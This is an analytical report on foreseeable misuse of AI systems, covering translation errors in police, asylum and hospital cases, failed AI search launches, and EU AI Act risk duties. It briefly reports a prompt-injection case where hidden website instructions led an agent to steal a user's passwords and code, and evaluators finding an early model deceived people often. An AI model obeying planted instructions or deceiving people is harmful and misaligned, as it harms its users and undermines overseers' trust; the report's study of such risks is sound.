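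One of them was Ryan Wolting, a highway patrol trooper in Kansas. At three in the morning on 21 September 2017, he stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop. *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, from the US District Court for the District of Kansas, describes the stop. When Wolting asked for permission to search the car, the program probably translated his question as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" This is a literal translation of "Can I search the car?", but *buscar* usually means to look for something. Translated back into English, the sentence became "Can I find the car?"

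Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah" and "go", and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. The court threw out the evidence in June 2018. An interpreter who reviewed the recording had counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand a question, and nobody could establish what Wolting had typed. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or destination, but not to get consent for an otherwise illegal search.

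The government had cited a Texas case in which a judge accepted almost the same Spanish phrase. There, the officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. So nearly the same translation was adequate for one driver and inadequate for another, a difference that a test of isolated sentences would not show.

A Pennsylvania trooper made a similar stop in December 2018. The translation app produced nothing for some of the driver's long answers and turned others into nonsense about a bear, a suitcase and a coat. The trooper had a Spanish consent form in the patrol car but instead used the app to ask to "see" the luggage. *Com. v. Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021), the appeal court's opinion, upheld the decision to exclude about 39 pounds of marijuana. The trooper chose the vague word "see", so even a perfect translation would have left the driver unsure what was being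 asked.

Both cases resemble the invented police desk, where one verb could mean "took" or "stole". The same safeguard, a stored copy of the original question, would have shown the court what Wolting asked. A designer could have learned about the unused form by spending a few nights with a patrol.

Translation errors can also cause trouble outside conversation. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation, which the worker hadn't chosen to use, rendered the caption in Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the worker and questioned them for several hours before discovering the mistake, according to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), from an interpreter's blog. No Arabic-speaking officer had checked the caption before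 the arrest. Facebook later apologised.

### Translation in asylum claims

ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* describes an internal manual that recommended free online translation to US immigration officers as "the most efficient approach" to reading some refugees' social media posts. The immigration agency's own draft review of a trial had found automatic translation insufficient. The manual left officers to decide when a post needed an expert, but an officer who can't read Urdu is unlikely to notice when the translation turns a joke into a threat. The agency has said that it doesn't refuse refugees based on social media information alone.

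Applicants use the tools as well. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* describes the case of Carlos, a Brazilian who couldn't read and spent six months in immigration detention in California. Carlos dictated an asylum application into a translation app on a tablet. The version that reached the court had reversed sentences and the wrong names for Carlos's city and state. A translator who later helped with the case thinks early attempts to secure Carlos's release were refused because of these mistakes.

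In other cases, a single mistranslated word seems to have led to a rejected claim. A woman described abuse by "mi jefe", which can colloquially mean "my father". Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* reports that she was at first denied asylum after an AI system translated it as "my boss". An anonymous translator interviewed in OPB's *Lost in translation* described a Dari statement in which "I" had become "we". The change made the statement contradict the applicant's first interview, and the judge rejected the case.

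The evidence of harm is weaker here than in the police cases, where courts examined recordings and heard from both sides. Most of these accounts come from translators, who know the files but also compete with machine translation for work. Nobody has published how often immigration agencies use machine translation, so the cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. They are useful for describing how a small error can matter. Asylum officials look for inconsistencies between statements, so an error that would be trivial in a hotel can make an honest applicant seem dishonest.

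Google told Context that it rigorously tested each of the 133 languages it then supported. OpenAI pointed to its policy against using its models for high-risk government decisions, including asylum. Neither measure would have helped Carlos. OpenAI's policy applied to governments, and he was an applicant. An asylum lawyer could probably have told either company in ten minutes that dates, names and pronouns deserve more attention than fluency.

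Some uses of AI translation end well. In October 2026 a British tribunal judge noticed a stray offer at the end of a witness's letter to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format". The witness explained that ChatGPT had translated the letter from Arabic and that a bilingual daughter had then compared the two versions. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, notes that nobody argued that the translation made the evidence less reliable. The daughter's check was a good safeguard, which Carlos did not have in detention.

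### Hospital translation, with and without the machine

A case like that of the nurse with the tourist app has also happened. In April 2022, staff at a Glasgow maternity hospital couldn't immediately reach a telephone interpreter for a Syrian patient who was bleeding dangerously, so they spent 15 minutes using Google Translate to explain that she needed emergency surgery. She woke to learn that surgeons had removed her womb. BBC's *NHS interpreting service problems contributed to patient deaths* doesn't attribute the injury to a mistranslation, and the hospital investigated her complaints and did not uphold them. Some patients are harmed because nobody translates for them at all. The BBC investigation also linked general failures of interpreting and communication to 80 cases in which babies died or suffered serious brain injuries.

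Tests show more clearly how well machine translation works. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages, and other translators scored the results without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they found errors that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

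| Language | Short sections with such an error: AI | Short sections: professional | Whole instructions with such an error: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The errors included "changes in sensation" becoming "changes in poetry" and a feeding tube becoming a test tube. The professionals also did poorly, with a serious error in more than half of their Chinese instructions. But a company that tested its app in Spanish and assumed the other languages were similar would have been badly wrong about Somali.

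The hospital had considered using a large language model. Its language staff preferred the specialised translator after a trial with two sets of instructions per language, and its technical leaders feared that a language model would invent things. The fear was reasonable, but it may have led the hospital to choose the weaker tool. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found five potentially harmful errors in translations by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot and none in those by ChatGPT-4. The study isn't conclusive, because it covered only four sets of instructions in three languages and used the versions available in September 2024. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude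 Sonnet translated 100 sets accurately, but Spanish is the easiest language in most such comparisons.

US health regulations require a qualified person to review machine translations when accuracy is essential, but time is a problem. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation of a document usually takes several days, while a family may leave an emergency department the same night. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in it. For many of the other 92%, it would be fair to compare a machine translation with instructions in English.

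*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* describes a study in which software that estimates the quality of each translation helped doctors decide when to rely on one, but missed the most clinically severe errors. This is a serious weakness because a doctor who sees no warning may become more confident in the translation. A tool limited to phrases that experts have already checked is safer, but it can't handle an unexpected question.

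The case for using AI translation is still getting stronger. Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation* that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The Somali results suggest that this argument also requires it to work in most languages, which nobody has shown yet. A hospital could check whether it works for its own patients by translating its instructions into their languages and testing them with the people who will read them.

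### Two search launches that failed within days

Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts, and hoped it would help researchers find and organise knowledge better than a search engine could. Its developers tested it mainly on benchmarks, where it did well. For example, it recalled technical equations correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3.

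Users instead had it write encyclopedia articles on the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass, and scientists found that it attributed invented papers to real researchers. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing" it. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's AI research, later told VentureBeat that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big.

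Meta must have known that Galactica made things up, because the website warned users that it did and told them never to follow its advice without checking. The company seems to have expected the warning to be enough, where Latour would have looked for a way to build the constraint into the system itself. The benchmarks couldn't correct this expectation, because they measured whether Galactica could produce the right equation, not how it responded when asked about something false. A few graduate students red-teaming the model for an afternoon would probably have produced the article about bears in space.

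Google had tested its product more widely. AI Overviews, which place a written answer above the links, became available to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. Within about ten days, people were sharing answers that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geology company had republished.

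Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said on 30 May that the company had used red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a portion of real traffic. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there was little serious material on the question, which Reid called a "data void". Some people had also invented odd searches to provoke mistakes, and some of the screenshots were fake. Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums.

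The explanation is plausible, and a replay of past searches would probably have missed the question too. A misuse case might have done better, because one precondition of the failure was the system treating any retrieved page as sincere. The testers could have collected satirical articles and old forum jokes, then asked the questions that each would answer, without having to think of the question about rocks in advance.

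Reid also reported that fewer than one in seven million queries with an AI Overview produced a violation of Google's content policies. That is a good rate of compliance, but an answer can give the wrong tax deadline without violating the policies.

### AI search answers since then

AI search has improved, but checks still find many faults. In a large study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. News is a hard test because the facts keep changing, and newer models have since replaced those the journalists assessed,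 so the figures are better evidence of which faults to look for than of how often they occur today.

Publishers had worried that people who got an answer would stop clicking. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one, and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, because searches that produce them may differ from those that don't. Google also disputed the study's method. But the prediction behind the hiking boot publisher's complaint now looks fairly sound.

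Some publishers have gone to court, including *Rolling Stone*'s owner, Penske Media, which sued Google in September 2025. That December, the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in its answers without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search results.

Manipulators have adapted too. In 2025 the *Washington Post* described a man who looked up a cruise line's phone number, called the one in Google's AI answer and reached a swindler. Planting false numbers on web pages is an old trick, but an AI answer makes it more effective because the searcher doesn't see the dubious page the number came from.

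How far propagandists have succeeded in the same way is less clear. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33% of the time. A study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August found such claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was spreading. The second finding fits Google's explanation of the answer about rocks. Attackers have the best chance of success on subjects where there is little else to read, so testers should look for these gaps before someone fills them.

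### Sorting the misses

OpenAI's distinction between misuse it hadn't imagined and misuse it had thought rare is a good start for sorting these failures, but it leaves out who is using the system and cases where a company expected a harm and went ahead.

Developers sometimes fail to foresee who will use a product. Google knew that people would translate questions, but there is no sign that it pictured a trooper asking for consent at the roadside or a detainee dictating an asylum claim. The best way to find such users is to follow the product into unfamiliar places, as Akrich did with the lighting kit. Stories written by interpreters and asylum lawyers would be cheaper and might work nearly as well.

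In other cases, the company expected the users but not what they would do. GPT-3's customers were developers and writers, and some of them wanted racist role-play. Propagandists used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses. Red-teaming with loose instructions and small pilots are suited to finding these uses because they let people do things the designers didn't ask for.

Companies foresaw some harms but judged them unlikely. Medical spam was one, and bad answers in AI Overviews were probably another, since Google had looked for them and evidently considered them acceptably rare. The companies needed better estimates of how often people would try something, and imagining more scenarios wouldn't have helped much. In GPT-3's case, those estimates became available only once it had customers.

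Finally, some companies foresee a harm and release the product anyway. Galactica is the clearest example, because its makers published the warning themselves. No method of foresight can correct this, because the failure lies in the decision to release. That decision may sometimes be right, though. A translation app that will certainly make mistakes can still be worth releasing if most patients would otherwise get a sheet written in English.

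The boundaries are uncertain because outsiders rarely know what a company discussed before a launch. The company may have anticipated a harm that looks unforeseen. The scheme also doesn't cover faults that begin with the model, such as calculator hacking, where the users did nothing new.

A list of misses is also biased, because prevented harms rarely leave a record. If OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019 discouraged a spammer, there is no evidence of it. If a hospital decides against machine translation into Somali, no family will report that "feeding tube" was translated as "test tube". Successful foresight is therefore hard to tell from a false alarm, as with the early warnings about discriminatory algorithms, and GPT-2 could be either. The refused request about Japan's prime minister is a rare case in which a record of the prevented use survived, and there the harm had apparently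 just moved elsewhere.

Hindsight distorts the list in the other direction, by making failures look easier to predict than they were. It now seems obvious that a search engine would repeat a joke about putting glue on pizza as if it were advice. In April 2024 that joke was one of millions of forum posts, and a tester who had named it in advance would have seemed eccentric. It is fairer to ask whether a reasonable test would have found some joke of that kind. Companies could make that easier to answer by publishing their fears before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, including the ones that later prove groundless.

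## How foresight enters law and release decisions

A company that publishes a list of possible harms before launching a product gives anyone who later sues it evidence that it knew about them. No law has required such a list for most AI products. The European Union's AI Act will require one for some systems, and the makers of the most capable models already have to assess certain dangers.

### Misuse without bad intentions

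Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the one that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The definition does not depend on the user's intentions, so a nurse who asks about allergies with an app meant only for tourists and a swindler who uses it for fraud are both misusing it in the legal sense.

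Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate further risks that show up in data gathered after release
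4. adopt measures against the risks from step 1.

The provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks that remain. It must also give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. In Latour's example, this order would mean considering a speed bump before a road sign. The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they froze their graders.

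The fourth step covers only the risks of intended use, so a provider could argue that it must study misuse but needn't mitigate it. A court would probably read the duty more broadly, because another paragraph of Article 9 requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated. *Recital 65*, which is explanatory and not binding by itself, also calls for providers to mitigate foreseeable misuse.

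The recital also narrows the duty by limiting foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour" and by not expecting providers to give a system extra training just to deal with misuse. Providers should explain their choices and, when relevant, involve outside stakeholders, so an interpreter might be among those consulted.

### Which systems, and from when

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check. The others are intended for uses listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, policing and asylum. The tourist app fits neither description. Even a tool built for asylum offices might not count as high-risk, because systems that perform only preparatory tasks can be excluded, and recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such a task. The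 mistakes in Carlos's asylum application suggest that more can depend on an initial document than recital 53 implies.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to limit their exposure. In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but a company's employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

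In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) made such exclusions less useful. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The guidelines won't be binding even once final, but they discourage companies from excluding uses in their terms while promoting them in public.

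As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but the EU postponed both, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

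### Risk scenarios in the Code of Practice

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. The people who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under these rules, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

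The Code covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks linked to the most advanced capabilities. Every signatory must examine four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Small-scale misuse, such as posting a batch of fake product reviews, would be unlikely to qualify.

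For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios that are "appropriate", including in number and level of detail. The Code contains no template, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers sample wording in its *Safety and Security Framework* that companies can adapt.

The company then uses the scenarios, along with tests of the model and evidence from sources such as incident databases, expert panels and interviews with the public, to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express the result in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It compares the result with limits it has set itself, allowing a safety margin for errors. It must consider uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company with a record of bad forecasts should leave a wider margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't go ahead until it has reduced it.

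By release, the company must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on how people have used the model, how it expects them to use it, and which assumptions are uncertain. The report must also explain why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. For each relevant test, it includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which lets officials check whether a score means what the company claims.

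Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, as the Code itself states. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that following it creates a presumption of compliance. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says that only following harmonised standards does so, and those don't yet exist for these models.

### The voluntary standards

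Two other documents, both voluntary, apply to far more products. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The table compares the records that each document calls for.

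| | Article 9 | Code of Practice | ISO/IEC 42005 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems | The most capable general-purpose models | Any AI system | Any AI system |
| Foreseen uses | Intended purpose and conditions of use | Past and expected uses, with uncertain assumptions | Intended and unintended uses, and the people affected | Intended purposes, beneficial uses, users and settings |
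| Foreseen misuses | Risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, with warnings in the instructions | Scenarios for each systemic risk, with estimates of probability and severity | Foreseeable misuse and failures, and the harm they could do | Likelihood and size of harmful effects, and the risks that remain |
| Who receives the record | Customers get the warnings, and regulators can ask for the rest | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

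NIST recommends judging likelihood from past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team, which are better evidence than the team's intuition. Its "manage" function includes deciding whether to deploy the system, though each organisation sets its own level of acceptable risk. Following either document would lead the tourist app's makers to record the nurse as a possible user, but they can ignore both unless a customer insists.

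### Where foreseeability ends

Such records could become evidence in court. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product. Courts will consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. They can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include an old misuse scenario.

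Writing a scenario doesn't by itself make the harm legally foreseeable. The "reasonably" in "reasonably foreseeable" refers to what a careful provider would expect, and people can imagine many things they have no reason to expect. A tool that generates thousands of scenarios will produce some that nobody should plan for. A scenario is still evidence, because a company that has read about a harm will struggle to argue that nobody could have thought of it. A public database of incidents can weaken that argument too, even if the company never consulted it.

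Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains the Act's approach to misuse through the principles of precaution and proportionality. Precaution supports acting against a severe harm even when the evidence is uncertain, while proportionality limits the burden on the provider. The burden of prevention therefore matters, as it did in an older negligence case. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and welding on a wharf set the oil alight. In 1966 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the case, held the ship's charterers liable to the owners of two damaged ships. A fire had been very unlikely, but the ship's engineer should have known it was possible and could easily have stopped the spill.

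That case was not about AI, and courts have yet to interpret Article 9. But the reasoning suggests that a company would have a poor excuse for ignoring a generated scenario if guarding against it were as cheap as providing a way to correct false biographies. An implausible scenario should carry less weight as the precaution becomes more expensive.

A lawyer might still advise a team not to run the generator, since a company that never looks for problems leaves fewer embarrassing documents. This would be bad advice for high-risk systems, because the Act requires the search and a provider without records would have nothing to show a regulator. The advice is harder to dismiss for other products. It is unclear how often this concern stops companies from looking.

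The worst file a company could have is one with ten thousand scenarios that nobody had read, because it would prove that the company had a warning and that no one considered it. A team can avoid this by grouping similar scenarios and recording why it rejected each group. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and legislators could reassure honest companies with a similar rule for scenarios. The rule shouldn't keep scenarios out of court altogether, or a company could protect itself by writing down a danger and doing nothing.

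### Agents and the people who deploy them

AI agents make misuse harder to foresee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. They argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used to derail it, which is probably true of the particular methods. But it was easy to predict that customers would ask for discounts, and a designer can cap discounts without guessing customers' excuses.

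Attackers can also take over someone else's agent. In one case, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its user's passwords and code. The user hadn't asked for anything harmful, so testing whether the agent refuses harmful requests from its user would not have revealed the problem.

The Act's most demanding rules on misuse apply to the makers of the underlying models. A deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, chooses the agent's tools and permissions, but for high-risk systems the deployer's main duty concerning misuse is to follow the provider's instructions. Some bans and transparency rules cover particular abuses, such as manipulation and deepfakes. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act addresses misuse "only indirectly" at the deployment stage.

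They also criticise Article 9 for covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Harm that emerges from an agent's interactions with people and other systems may fall outside the article. The limit may exclude less than they fear, since providers can design agents with spending caps and narrow permissions. But a provider can't choose sensible permissions for every office that might use its agent, which is a good reason to ask more of deployers.

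From December 2027, the Act will require certain deployers of high-risk AI to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment, which it plans to turn into an automated tool. A police force that completes the template carefully might think of the brother accused of theft, but it might not think of hijackers, because the form is about rights.

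### From a finding to a decision

Suppose the translation app's maker plans to add Somali. Before release, testers have the app translate 300 medicine instructions, and it gets the dose or frequency wrong in 12 of them (4%).

The company first has to settle who decides. The Code lets the executives who manage a risk also run the business that creates it, but bars the executive who monitors the process from doing so. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that this division of responsibilities needs more clarification than the Code's rules on resources and risk culture. The app's maker doesn't have to follow the Code, but it could divide responsibilities in a similar way so that the person responsible for meeting the launch date can't dismiss the finding alone.

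The company could accept the risk, as it might if the errors were in menus, where a diner can send back the wrong dish. But a patient can't undo an overdose and never agreed to the risk.

It might help to redesign the app to copy numbers exactly and show the original sentence beside the translation. Suppose the testers then repeat the 300 instructions and find three errors. This is a clear improvement, but with so few errors the true rate could still be above 2%. As in red-teaming, the retest should also include new instructions.

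The company could limit sentences about medicines to phrases that experts have checked. Some users would then turn to a worse app, or go home with a sheet in English. It could instead release the feature in stages, starting with a few clinics where interpreters can check the output. The company would learn little about tourists, but the results would come from the people most likely to be harmed.

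Monitoring alone would be a weak safeguard, because a patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that the app caused it, and the company would have to store sensitive conversations to find out. Withholding Somali altogether would protect the company's reputation but deny travellers a useful tool because of an error in medical sentences.

One reasonable decision would be to release Somali for travel, allow only checked phrases about medicines, and run the clinic trial. The company should decide beforehand which error rates would lead it to expand or withdraw the feature, because after a popular launch it will be under pressure to accept almost any rate.

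Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that early versions of the model followed harmful instructions too readily, and would even help plan terrorist attacks. This was partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training examples. Anthropic changed the training and judged the problem largely fixed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so often, and Anthropic released a later one. Anthropic hadn't established that the model would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it added stricter filters and security.

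Here the tests changed both the model and the conditions of its release. Outsiders could rarely confirm this for the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. But Anthropic ran most of the tests, chose what to publish and decided when the fix was good enough. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' misgivings block a launch even if the metrics look good. That promise also depends on the company's willingness to block its own launches.

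### Paperwork and outside testing

A company can meet many of these requirements by producing documents, and it has reasons to stop there. Delaying a release costs more than writing a scenario that leads to no change. The person who writes the assessment may report to the manager who wants to launch. Staff who already fill in templates after the fact will probably fill in a longer one the same way.

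Regulators can read the documents but need skilled people to check them. Uuk summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The people who led the Code's drafting had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Enforcement has begun modestly. After widely reported safety incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments.

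Independent testing would make a false or careless declaration riskier. The Code already requires a signatory that uses no outside evaluator before release to justify the omission. After release, the signatory must normally give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Experts favour going further. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of those surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey collected opinions and did not measure the effects of audits.

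Mandatory testing can delay useful products, and small companies may struggle to pay for it. Companies may also prepare for the test, and an evaluator who depends on them for future work may hesitate to fail them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that evaluations at set intervals are poorly suited to misuse that unfolds over a long period. A regulator could reduce some of these problems by choosing the evaluator and allowing unannounced tests after release.

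The case for a legal requirement is strongest where a mistake could be severe and the people at risk have no say. A diner can give up on a bad translation app, and the company will notice the lost customer, but a Somali-speaking patient may not even know which app the nurse used. A small outside test of medicine instructions, in languages the company didn't choose, would cost little compared with the harm it could prevent. No European rule now requires such a test for an app sold to tourists.
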